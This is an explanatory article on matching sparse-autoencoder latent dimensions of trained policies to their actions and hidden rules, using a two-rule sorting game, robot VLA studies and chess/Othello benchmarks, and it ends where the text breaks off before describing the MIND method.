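# Matching a Policy's Latent Dimensions to Its Actions, Its Successes and the Rules It Follows

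## The policy, its latent dimensions and a sorting game with two hidden rules

In machine learning, a policy is a trained network that chooses an action based on its observations and memory. For example, it might turn camera images into a robot arm's movements or choose a move from the position on a game board. Engineers set the training procedure, but they don't specify how the network should choose. It learns this during training, and what it learns is spread across its many numerical weights. At each decision (one moment at which the policy chooses an action), the network's layers compute intermediate vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent.

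One approach rewrites each vector as a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then looks at what the policy is doing whenever a given entry is nonzero, or active. The entries are latent dimensions, which much of the literature calls features. When a latent dimension is active, can a researcher say what the policy is doing, such as picking up a circle or closing a gripper, and whether it is doing so under a particular rule? The second question is harder because a policy can act on a rule that turns out to be the wrong one.

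### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron, meaning one coordinate of the vector, is rarely interpretable on its own, although it is the simplest thing to examine. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Robot policies have the same problem. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost every coordinate is non-zero at almost every step, and that no single coordinate has a meaning such as "the gripper is grasping the black bowl".

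The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more quantities than it has coordinates, so the quantities have to share coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic and Harvard, studied this in very small networks, including one that had to fit five features into two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example, in which a vector of two numbers represents colour, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). The three directions are 120 degrees apart. The first coordinate is nonzero for all three colours, so it does not represent red alone.

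When three colours share two coordinates, different colours can land on the same point. A dark red with one third of full red lands on (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colours can be present at once. Similarly, a layer can hold many more quantities than it has coordinates if only a few are present at any one decision.

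A mixed neuron does not by itself prove superposition, however. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that two quantities can lie along perpendicular directions and still produce mixed neurons if those directions sit at 45 degrees to the coordinate axes. Each neuron then responds to both quantities, although a rotation would separate them perfectly. In both cases, the practical task is to find better directions to read than the coordinate axes.

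### How a sparse autoencoder finds other directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers fit to vectors recorded from another network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models, and studies of policies have adopted much the same method.

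The SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the policy's vector h, with d numbers, into a code z with m numbers, where m is usually larger than d:

z = ReLU(W h + b)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so entries of the code can be exactly zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up directions u₁, u₂ and so on, one per latent dimension, each weighted by its entry in the code:

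ĥ = c + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + zₘuₘ

Here W, b, c and the directions are all learned. The entry zᵢ is the activation of latent dimension i. Fitting minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The loss uses no labels. Its first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and its second penalizes the total activation, so a larger λ leaves fewer dimensions active. Each direction has length one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

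The three colour directions illustrate the effect of the sparsity penalty. If they are both the decoder's directions and the rows of W, with b and c at zero, then multiplying the vector h = (0.8, 0) by W gives 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, leaving the code (0.8, 0, 0), from which the decoder rebuilds h exactly. The code (1.3, 0.5, 0.5) would also rebuild h exactly, but with λ = 0.1 its penalty is 0.23, compared with 0.08 for the first code, so the loss is lower for the code with one active dimension. This encoder separates the colours less well when several are present. If red and green are both present at 0.8, it returns the right dimensions but at half strength, 0.4 each. If all three colours are present equally, the vector is (0, 0), the same as when no colour is present, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

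Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the result with a toy code of six numbers, (0.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0.5), taken as a robot's arm comes down toward a bowl. The three active dimensions are named "arm approaching the bowl", "gripper closing next" and "arm going down next". The dimension for "gripper near the bowl" is at zero. Together, these values indicate that the policy is about to close the gripper too early.

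The researcher chooses those names, since the SAE supplies only numbers and directions. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the directions as candidates. An SAE returns a code for any vector, whether or not the policy uses the directions in it. The researcher also sets the number of latent dimensions, so that number is not a count of what the network represents.

### A game whose rule the experimenter knows

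Checking a name requires something to check it against, which most trained systems lack. In *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that researchers may know the correct label of an image without knowing what about the image makes it correct. They prefer tasks in which the experimenter has fixed what there is to learn. In one such task, the Game of Hidden Rules, the experimenter writes a rule that the player never sees, and a program can check every move against it.

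The game began as a way to compare people with machines. *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?* (Bier, Kantor and colleagues, 2019) described coloured blocks on a line of 20 positions, with a bucket at each end. One player makes up a rule about which block may go where and when, and the other tries moves until the line is clear. The aim was to find pairs of rules where one is harder for people and the other is harder for machines. Bier and colleagues chose to measure how well a machine plays rather than extract the rule it had learned. They argued that a policy holds its rule only implicitly, and that even a readable version would need another measure of how well it agrees with the true rule. Matching latent dimensions to rules addresses the part of the problem they set aside.

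*The Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) gave the game its present form: a six-by-six board, four corner buckets numbered 0 to 3, and pieces that by default come in four shapes and four colours. The experimenter can use a small rule language to tie buckets to shape, colour, position or the order of earlier moves. A piece leaves the board if the rule permits the move and otherwise stays where it was. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Menkov and colleagues, 2023) tested human players and learning algorithms on the same rules. One rule assigns each shape to its own bucket, so a random move is right a quarter of the time.

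*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) uses the game to test whether an SAE can recover what a policy is doing. Its version of the game has nine objects on the board and two possible rules, both of which depend only on shape.

| Object shape | Bucket under rule R1 | Bucket under rule R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
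| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

At the start of each episode (one attempt at clearing a board, also called a rollout in the robotics literature), the environment picks one of the rules. The policy never receives a label for it. The rules disagree on every shape, so one well-chosen move is enough to identify the rule. If a circle goes into bucket 0 and stays there, the rule is R1; if the game rejects it, the rule is R2. Trying a circle in bucket 2 would not help, because both rules forbid it. Identifying the rule takes both the shape and the bucket, since each bucket accepts one shape under R1 and a different one under R2. The objects also have colours, sizes and positions, which are irrelevant to both rules, so we can test whether the latent dimensions track the features the rules depend on or just any visible features.

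### The agent

The policy is a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with six layers, eight attention heads and vectors of 256 numbers. It reads the game as one sequence of tokens, with up to eight completed rounds followed by the current board. The tokens give the coordinates, shape, colour and size of each object, and the chosen coordinates, bucket and verdict for each earlier attempt.

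This history includes rejected moves. The agents in Mathew and colleagues (2025) saw only their recent successful boards and the corresponding actions. In the two-rule game, such a record would omit the most useful evidence, a failed first move. History seems to matter for other rules too. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which agents shown only the current board did not reproduce the learning of agents with a record of past moves.

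The policy builds each move in steps. It picks an x-coordinate, then a y-coordinate given x, then a bucket given both:

P(x, y, bucket) = P(x) · P(y | x) · P(bucket | x, y)

Before each step, the sequence contains a marker that prompts the next part of the move. Tan and colleagues saved the policy's vector at these three markers, the decision tokens, and fitted the SAE to the saved vectors. The policy has already chosen an object when it reaches the bucket marker, so the vector there can reflect both the chosen shape and the coming choice of bucket. The SAE's loss has the two standard terms and a third that encourages the code to predict the policy's action scores.

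Training took two stages. In the first, the network imitated successful moves from a scripted program, with failed moves left in the history as context. This mostly taught it the format of a move. By the end, it pointed to a real object 99.97% of the time but chose the same bucket as the script in only 58% of cases. The second stage was reinforcement learning over 10,000 episodes of up to 100 attempts each, using Advantage Actor-Critic, which makes a move more likely when it turns out better than a learned estimate predicted. Tan and colleagues froze the weights before recording the rollouts for analysis, so any change in the policy's behaviour within an episode must come from the history in its input.

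### Probe and switch

On the first move of an episode, the policy has had no feedback and the board looks the same under either rule, so no policy can do better than an even chance. A sensible policy tries one mapping and switches to the other if the game rejects the move. This leads to an average of half a rejected move per board of nine objects, or 0.5/9 ≈ 0.056 rejections per object.

Two of the published rollouts follow this pattern. Under R1, the policy first puts a triangle into bucket 2, which is the R2 answer, and the game rejects it. It then puts a triangle into bucket 3, which R1 permits, and the game also accepts its third move, into bucket 1. Under R2, the policy starts from the same default mapping, which is now correct, so its first move succeeds and it doesn't need to switch.

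The third move under R1 is stronger evidence than the second. A policy that merely avoided repeating a failed move might also have tried the triangle in another bucket. But under R1 bucket 1 accepts only stars, and the policy placed the star correctly at the first attempt, with no earlier feedback on a star. We would expect this if the rejected triangle had changed the mapping for every shape. Still, the policy could have guessed correctly among the four buckets in any one rollout. Tan and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative, and they show examples of switching but do not report how often it happens.

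### Precision, recall and base rate

To match a latent dimension to behaviour, a researcher first chooses a concept, which is a yes-or-no fact about a decision, such as "the chosen object is a circle". The dimension fires at a decision when its activation is above a threshold. Tan and colleagues set the threshold at zero. Ahmed and colleagues try several thresholds, each a fraction of the highest activation the dimension reached during fitting, on the grounds that weak firings spread over many kinds of situation. Each decision then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the concept is true and whether the dimension fires. The counts below are invented for illustration.

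| | Dimension fires | Dimension silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen object is a circle | 180 | 70 | 250 |
| Chosen object is another shape | 20 | 730 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the dimension's firings on which the concept is true, here 180/200 = 0.90. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the dimension fires, here 180/250 = 0.72. Either can be perfect while the other is low. A dimension that fired only once, on a circle, would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.004. One that fired at every decision would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25.

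That last figure, 250/1,000, is the base rate, which is how often the concept is true regardless of the dimension. Precision is hard to interpret without it. A precision of 0.90 is impressive for circles, which make up a quarter of the choices in the table. The same precision would be unremarkable for "the game accepts the move", because a policy that probes and switches perfectly needs 9.5 attempts on average to place nine objects, so about 95% of its moves succeed.

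"R2 is in force" and "the move fits R2" are separate concepts, and at the first move of an episode they are almost unrelated. A dimension that fires only when the policy opens by putting a circle into bucket 1 would have a precision of 1 for "the move fits R2" but about 0.5 for "R2 is in force". The second value is no better than the base rate, even though the policy is acting on R2 every time the dimension fires.

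## Building a behaviour profile from a dimension's strongest decisions

Researchers can compute precision and recall only for a concept that someone has already proposed. To find a candidate concept for an unnamed dimension, they usually collect the decisions on which it is most active and look for what those decisions have in common. Ahmed and colleagues describe the version common in language-model research, where a person reads the top-activating examples and names the dimension after what they share. A policy's examples come with actions and outcomes, so a researcher can count those as well as read the examples. The resulting behaviour profile summarises the actions, timing and outcomes of the decisions on which the dimension is active.

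### The top-k procedure

In the sorting game, the procedure for one dimension j has six steps:

1. Freeze the policy and run it for many episodes. At every decision, save the internal vector and log the board, the chosen object, the bucket, the step number, the earlier attempts with their verdicts, and the verdict on the current move.
2. Pass each saved vector through the SAE's encoder and keep the activation zⱼ(n) for each decision n.
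3. Sort the decisions by zⱼ(n), from highest to lowest.
4. Keep the first k decisions.
5. For each logged property, count how often each value occurs among the k decisions, and divide by k to get its share.
6. Display the boards for the few strongest decisions, so that a person can spot a pattern that the log has no column for.

We need to compare the shares with the base rates. Suppose k is 64, and 60 of the chosen objects are circles and 16 are red. The share of circles is 0.94, far above the 0.25 we would expect if the policy chose the four shapes equally often. The share of red objects is 0.25, so if the four colours are equally common, there is no sign that colour matters to this dimension.

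Some choices in the procedure affect the profile. In the sorting game, for example, pooling the vectors from the three decision tokens would mix moments before and after the policy settles on an object, and could list the same move three times.

Robot policies have a similar problem with repetition, because consecutive moments of one grasp look almost identical and could fill the list of strongest moments. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) therefore look up both the strongest moments overall and the ten rollouts where the dimension peaks highest.

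The value of k matters too. If a dimension fires on 70 decisions, the top 64 are nearly all of them, but if it fires on 7,000, they are less than 1%. If it fires on only 40, the top 64 include 24 decisions on which it doesn't fire. Ahmed and colleagues use thresholds that adapt to the dimension, since each is a fraction of its maximum. The chosen threshold becomes part of the name, so a dimension might stand for "gripper closing next" only when it is above half its maximum.

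### Two profiles from the sorting game

Tan and colleagues present two profiles, each built from the 64 strongest decisions for one dimension and shown with the four strongest boards. In one, the policy picks a circle at the start of an episode and sends it to bucket 1. In the other, for dimension 8720, the policy picks a square and sends it to bucket 2.

The circle move fits only R2, and the square move fits only R1. Tan and colleagues interpret the circle profile as a probe, in which the policy tries R2 before it gets any feedback on which rule is in force. They interpret dimension 8720 as a successful action under R1. The outcomes fit both interpretations, since about half of the circle moves succeed and the square moves are consistently correct.

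The first interpretation depends on the step number. Without it, the profile would be "circle to bucket 1", which also describes an ordinary move late in an R2 episode, when there is nothing left to find out. Interpreting the move as a probe is also consistent with the two published rollouts, which both open with an R2 move.

For dimension 8720, the preceding feedback is the more useful column. If the policy always starts with R2, it should send a square to bucket 2 only after the game has rejected an R2 move, so nearly all of the 64 decisions should have a rejection earlier in the episode. The log has to cover the whole episode to check this, because by the tenth attempt the opening rejection is no longer in the policy's eight-round input, and the policy must rely on the R1 moves the game has accepted since.

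Neither profile covers a whole rule, though. A dimension that represented "the policy is following R1" should also activate on the R1 moves for the other three shapes.

### Weighting all decisions by activation

A top-64 list gives the 64th decision full weight and the 65th none. Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this by giving every example a weight that grows with the activation. They studied a Transformer that decodes brain recordings rather than a policy, but the method carries over. Mice watched striped patterns drifting in one of eight directions at one of five temporal frequencies, and the network predicted both from activity in the visual cortex. For each of the SAE's 192 dimensions, Freeman and colleagues computed a table with five rows and eight columns:

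Pⱼ(a, b) = Σₙ wⱼ(n) · pₙ(a) · qₙ(b)

wⱼ(n) = exp|zⱼ(n)| / Σₘ exp|zⱼ(m)|

Here pₙ(a) is the network's probability for frequency a on trial n, and qₙ(b) is its probability for direction b. The table therefore describes the network's predictions, which often differed from what the mouse saw because the network got each property right only about 45% of the time. In the sorting game, the equivalent would be a four-by-four table of shapes and buckets, filled with the policy's probabilities. If the policy gave two buckets similar probabilities, both would receive weight, whereas a top-k table records only the bucket it chose.

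The exponential weights distort the profile when a dimension's activation is usually zero, because exp(0) is 1 and decisions with zero activation still count. Suppose that a dimension fires on 10 of 1,000 decisions, always with an activation of 4, and that all ten are circles going to bucket 1. Each of the ten has a weight of about 55 before normalisation, for a total of 546, while the other 990 decisions have a total weight of 990. The ten decisions therefore make up only 36% of the profile, and the rest is close to the base rate. With an activation of 8, they would make up 97%, so the profile also depends on the scale of the activations. Weights proportional to the activation would avoid both problems, since decisions with zero activation would get zero weight and rescaling the activations would not change the profile.

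Freeman and colleagues also computed a second table from confident trials, in which the network gave some direction or frequency a probability above 0.5. They averaged the dimension's absolute activation in each of the 40 cells and rescaled the table. This table shows how active the dimension is for each label, rather than which labels are common when it is active, so a label no longer scores highly just because it is common. By this measure, the median SAE dimension responded strongly in 40% of the cells, compared with 90% for the coordinates of the network's original vectors.

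### Statistics over whole rollouts

A top-k list and a weighted table both ignore the order of the decisions. Order matters a great deal for a robot, where one rollout may contain hundreds of steps and a dimension may be active for a moment or for the whole attempt. Swann and colleagues studied two vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The two models are π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and the open-source OpenVLA. To sort through thousands of dimensions, they computed four statistics for each one:

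- **Episode coverage** is the number of rollouts in which the dimension fires at least once, divided by the number of all rollouts.
- **Mean onset count** is the number of times the dimension switches on in a rollout, averaged over the rollouts in which it fires.
- **Relative run length** is the average number of steps for which the dimension stays on after an onset, divided by the length of the rollout, again averaged over the rollouts in which it fires.
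- **Mean activation magnitude** is the dimension's highest activation in a rollout, averaged over the same rollouts.

A dimension switches on when its activation rises above 0.1 and switches off only when it returns to exactly zero, which keeps noise from adding onsets. For example, an invented ten-step rollout has activations 0, 0, 0.05, 0.6, 0.9, 0.08, 0, 0, 0.7 and 0. The 0.05 at step 3 is too low to switch the dimension on, so it switches on at step 4 and stays on through step 6, where 0.08 is still above zero. It is on again at step 9, which gives two onsets and four active steps. The average run is two steps, the relative run length is 0.2, and the peak is 0.9.

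The number of times a dimension switches on during a task can be a strong clue to its meaning. Swann and colleagues found that dimension 1129 in π0.5 switches on twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two, as we would expect if it marks each grasp and each placement. The video frames support this interpretation. Dimension 1902 is active between those onsets, while the robot carries the object, and its activation rises as the object nears its goal. Both dimensions fire in more than 99% of the rollouts from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks.

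Swann and colleagues then used the four statistics to separate "general" dimensions, which respond to the same kind of event in many rollouts, from "memorized" ones, which are tied to a particular episode or scene. They labelled 30 dimensions by hand for each dataset and fitted a logistic regression to the labels. In one layer of the π0.5 model trained on LIBERO, this classifier classified only 32 of 2,044 dimensions as general. The researchers acknowledge that the statistics can be misleading. Some dimensions look general because they fire in many kinds of episode, but they fire only at the beginning or end. Others respond to a general event that is rare in the dataset, so the classifier classifies them as memorized.

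The circle-probing dimension in the sorting game would be another awkward case. It should switch on at most once per episode, and only in episodes that the policy opens with a circle. Memorized dimensions typically have a low onset count and limited coverage too, but the policy can use the circle probe on any board with a circle.

In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) applied the same four statistics to seven robot policies, some of which predict future images as well as actions. They advise against interpreting any statistic alone. For example, a dimension with low coverage and a high peak may be tied to a few episodes rather than inactive. A long run may come from a memorized scene or, in a policy that predicts future images, from a prediction that persists over many steps.

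None of the four statistics refers to what the robot did. Mai and colleagues add one that does, called action predictiveness. They predict the next stretch of actions A from the dimension's activation alone, using a linear fit Â, and compare the error with that of always predicting the average Ā:

APⱼ = 1 − Σ‖A − Â‖² / Σ‖A − Ā‖²

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than always predicting the average. The value shows whether the dimension carries information about upcoming movement, but not which movement.

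### Finding the events first

The methods so far start from the activations and then look for matching behaviour. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) start from the behaviour instead. They use the robot's movements, not the SAE, to find the key events in a rollout, and then score every dimension that ever fires by how its activation changes around those events. Nobody has to pick promising dimensions by hand and compare them with video.

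The key moments, or keyframes, come from a method called Automatic Waypoint Extraction, which Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Waypoint-Based Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* to make demonstrations easier for robots to imitate. It looks for the smallest set of points on the robot's path such that straight lines between them stay close to the real path:

minimise the number of waypoints, subject to maxₜ (distance from xₜ to the straight-line path) ≤ η

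Here xₜ is the robot's position at step t, and η is the largest error allowed. The algorithm first checks whether one straight line from start to end keeps the error within η. If not, it tries every intermediate point as a place to split the path, solves the two halves in the same way, and keeps the split that needs the fewest waypoints. The constraint uses the maximum error because a low average could hide a large miss at a point critical to the task.

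For instance, if a robot hand moves straight down to a bowl and then straight back up, three waypoints are enough: the start, the grasp at the lowest point, and the end. Waypoints usually coincide with events like the grasp because robots tend to cross empty space in nearly straight lines and change direction when they reach, grasp or release something. With η = 0.05, Jin and colleagues obtained about four keyframes per rollout on three of LIBERO's four task suites, and six or seven on the suite with longer tasks.

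They applied the method only to the position of the robot's hand. They point out that it therefore produces no keyframe if an object slips from the gripper or the policy switches to a different object but the hand's path stays the same.

Jin and colleagues next group keyframes that show the same event in different rollouts of a task. They describe each keyframe by an embedding of five camera frames around it, the hand's position and gripper state, and how far the rollout has progressed. Position alone is not enough because a robot may grasp one object and later release another in almost the same place. They give the images the most weight and progress the least. A clustering algorithm groups similar keyframes, and they discard any group that appears in fewer than half of the task's rollouts. This left 173 of 230 groups for OpenVLA and 172 of 200 for π0.5, or roughly four recurring events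 per task.

### Matching the shape of the activation

To score a dimension, Jin and colleagues take its activations from five steps before a keyframe to five steps after it and compare them with three templates. With δ as the number of steps from the keyframe and w as the width of the window on each side, these are:

- **Pulse:** 1 − |δ|/(w + 1), which peaks at the keyframe.
- **Step-up:** −1 before the keyframe and +1 from the keyframe onwards.
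- **Step-down:** +1 before the keyframe and −1 from the keyframe onwards.

A pulse would suit a dimension that marks the moment of contact, and a step-up one that stays active while the gripper is closed. Before the comparison, they subtract each template's mean and scale it to length one. The score is the sum of the products of template and activation, with negative results set to zero:

s = max(0, Σ template(δ) · z(keyframe + δ))

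Some invented traces show how this differs from averaging the activation. They use a window of two steps on each side.

| Activation around the keyframe | Average | Best template | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | None | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | Step-up | 1.10 |
| 10, 10, 11, 11, 11 | 10.6 | Step-up | 1.10 |
| 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 | 1.2 | Step-up | 2.19 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | Pulse | 0.72 |

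A constant activation scores zero however high it is, because the centred template sums to zero. The score still depends on the size of the change, so a dimension with large swings can outrank one that follows the event more closely but varies less.

If an event occurs more than once in a rollout, Jin and colleagues average the scores for each template and keep the best template. They then average over rollouts to get one score per event for the dimension. These scores form its behaviour profile, which shows whether the dimension responds to one event, such as releasing a bowl, or to many phases of the task. To rank the dimensions for a whole suite, they average over all events. This penalises specialised dimensions, because one that scores 3.6 at a single event out of 36 and zero at the rest averages 0.1, the same as one that scores 0.1 at every event.

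The sorting game would not need keyframe extraction, since the log already marks the first rejection. A dimension that represents "follow R1" should rise sharply at that point and stay high, whatever shape the policy picks next. Dimension 8720 should fire only at the later squares.

### What each summary keeps and loses

| Summary | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k table | The action, context and outcome of the strongest decisions | Weaker firings and how often the dimension fires |
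| Activation-weighted table | Some contribution from every decision | The order of decisions and the individual examples |
| Rollout statistics | How widely, how often, how long and how strongly the dimension fires | Which action the policy takes |
| Event-aligned score | Changes in activation around recurring movements | The steady level of activation, and events that leave the hand's path unchanged |

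The choice of summary can change nearly all of the dimensions a researcher looks at. Jin and colleagues compared the top of the event-aligned ranking with two rankings by magnitude, one using the average activation near events and the other the average over all steps. For the last layer they studied in OpenVLA, the event-aligned ranking shared only 5% of its top dimensions with either magnitude ranking, or one of the 20 selected (five for each of four suites). The two magnitude rankings shared 95% with each other. A dimension that is strong near events is therefore usually strong throughout the task, so averaging only around events does little to identify the dimensions that respond to them. Silencing the event-aligned dimensions also lowers OpenVLA's success rate more than silencing those chosen by magnitude.

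For π0.5, the event-aligned and magnitude rankings shared 48% of their top dimensions, far more than chance would produce in dictionaries of 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions. Many of the most active dimensions in this policy therefore also change sharply at events. The gap between OpenVLA's 5% and π0.5's 48% may not reflect a difference between the policies themselves. The OpenVLA figure comes from one layer and an SAE with 32,768 dimensions, of which only 8% ever fired, while the π0.5 figure averages over eight layers with much smaller SAEs and counts only the top three dimensions in each.

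## Scoring the match between a dimension and an action or a rule

A behaviour profile suggests a name for a dimension. To test how well the name fits, researchers compute a score over all the decisions, including those where the dimension fires weakly or does not fire when it should. The score may apply to a whole group of dimensions, to the best dimension for each concept, or to one dimension and its proposed name. The same SAE can do well on one score and badly on another. A high score for actions does not necessarily mean that any dimension represents the rule behind them.

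### Recall for a group of dimensions

Tan and colleagues start with the precision of every dimension j for a concept c:

Prec(j, c) = P(c is true | zⱼ > 0)

They then set a precision threshold p and collect every dimension that reaches it:

D(c, p) = {j : Prec(j, c) ≥ p}

The recall of this group is the share of the concept's occurrences on which at least one member fires:

Recall(c, p) = P(zⱼ > 0 for at least one j in D(c, p) | c is true)

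Raising p can only remove dimensions from the group, so recall falls or stays the same. To avoid relying on one threshold, Tan and colleagues average the recall over all thresholds from 0.30 to 0.98. They call the result the normalised area under the curve:

nAUC(c) = 1/(0.98 − 0.30) · ∫ Recall(c, p) dp, for p from 0.30 to 0.98

For example, suppose three dimensions match "the chosen object is a circle" with precisions of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40, and fire on 40%, 30% and 20% of the circle decisions, respectively, with no overlap. Recall is 0.9 for thresholds up to 0.40, 0.7 from there up to 0.70, 0.4 from there up to 0.95, and zero above that. The nAUC is (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.4)/0.68, or about 0.59.

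Tan and colleagues computed these scores on 10,000 held-out samples for eight concepts, one for each shape and each bucket:

| Concepts | nAUC | Group recall at p = 0.8 | Group precision at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.912 | 0.892 | 0.617 |

The buckets have a perfect nAUC, but nAUC measures only recall. Group precision, in the last column, is the share of a group's firings on which the concept is true. For buckets it is 0.513, so the policy is choosing a different bucket on nearly half of the decisions where a bucket's group fires. If each bucket receives a quarter of the moves, a typical bucket group must fire on about 49% of all decisions (0.25 × 1.000/0.513). A typical shape group fires on about 27%.

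The action-score term in the SAE's loss may have favoured the buckets, since an action includes a bucket but not a shape. Tan and colleagues suggest that the shapes differ from one another because the policy tends to clear some before others, which changes how often each kind of decision appears in the samples.

### How precise dimensions can form an imprecise group

A group at p = 0.8 can have a precision of only 0.513 even though each of its dimensions is right at least 80% of the time. This happens because the group combines its dimensions with a logical OR, so it fires whenever any of them does.

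Suppose ten dimensions each fire on 100 decisions. All ten fire on the same 80 circles, but each also has 20 false alarms of its own. The group then fires on 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 decisions, so its precision is 80/280, or 29%. The nine extra dimensions add 180 false alarms and no recall. With two such dimensions the precision would be 67%, and with four, 50%.

A group can also be more precise than its members, so the members' precision does not determine the group's. If the ten dimensions shared the same 20 false alarms and each fired on a different set of 80 circles, the group's precision would be 800/820, or 98%.

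Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the metric can hide redundancy, and they do not report how many dimensions each group contains. Their figures imply a minimum if the members' precision and the group's were measured on the same samples. A member with a precision of at least 0.8 has at most 0.25 false alarms per hit, while a group with a precision of 0.513 has about 0.95. At least one of the bucket groups must therefore have four or more members.

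It is also unclear whether the scores would hold on new decisions. Tan and colleagues don't mention using separate samples to select and score a group, or requiring a minimum number of firings. A dimension that fires only once in the 10,000 samples, on a circle, has a precision of 1 for "circle", so it joins the circle group at every threshold and adds one decision to the group's recall. Among thousands of dimensions, some will match a concept this way by chance. Selecting the groups on half of the samples and scoring them on the other half would show how much of the recall remains.

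### The best single dimension for each fact

An older score measures whether an SAE contains one good dimension for each concept. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, developed it on Transformers that predict the next move in chess or Othello. In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and capture the opponent's discs by enclosing a line of them. The models receive only lists of moves, but a program can replay the moves and label every square. This gives many yes-or-no facts to test, such as "there is a knight on f3".

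To combine precision and recall, Karvonen and colleagues use the F1 score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.72 give an F1 of 0.80. For the groups in the sorting game, the average precision and recall at p = 0.8 give an F1 of about 0.75 for shapes and 0.68 for buckets, the opposite of their order by nAUC.

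For each fact, coverage takes the F1 of the dimension that predicts it best, and then averages over the facts:

Coverage = average over facts g of [ maximum over dimensions i and firing levels t of F1(i, t; g) ]

The firing level t is a fraction of the dimension's maximum activation, from 0 to 0.9. The best level was usually 0.2 or lower.

A second score, board reconstruction, uses all the dimensions together. For each dimension, Karvonen and colleagues use 1,000 games to list the facts it predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a fact is true whenever any dimension listed for it fires, then compute the F1 of the rebuilt board. Tan and colleagues combine dimensions with the same OR, but unlike their score, this one penalizes false alarms and is computed on games that weren't used to make the lists.

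| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers fit to the model's vectors using the correct labels. Its scores show that the vectors contain nearly all the information about the board, including some that the SAE misses.

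The SAE does much better on reconstruction than on coverage. We would expect this if several dimensions share each fact. Suppose that four dimensions fire only when a knight is on f3, and each covers a different quarter of those positions. One of them might respond to a common arrangement of pieces that includes the knight. The best F1 of any single dimension is 2 × 1 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.4, but the four together predict the knight perfectly.

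Coverage also has a floor that depends on the base rate b. A dimension that fires at every position has a precision of b and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2b/(1 + b). For a fact that is true a quarter of the time, this is 0.4. A moderate coverage score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline such as the random-weights model.

Later studies have kept using these scores. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) applied coverage directly to the neurons of chess models, without an SAE. A model with an especially wide layer scored 0.53, compared with 0.45 for an SAE fitted to a narrower model, at a similar total number of parameters.

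Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used both scores to compare eight types of SAE on OthelloGPT, a Transformer trained on random legal games. They noticed that the standard code divides Othello coverage by 192 facts, three for each square, but ignores the 64 facts about blank squares, so the highest possible score is 128/192, or 0.667. They left their values uncorrected so that readers could compare them with the 2024 results. If the SAE's 0.52 in the table has the same maximum, it corresponds to 0.78 on the 128 facts that are scored. The probe's 0.99 cannot have that maximum, so the gap between the SAE and the probe would be smaller than it looks.

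### A name that has to hold twice

Coverage starts from a fact and looks for a dimension that matches it. To interpret what a policy is doing at a given moment, a researcher instead starts from the active dimensions and needs a reliable name for each. Ahmed and colleagues assign these names by a fixed rule in MIND, their method for explaining robot failures.

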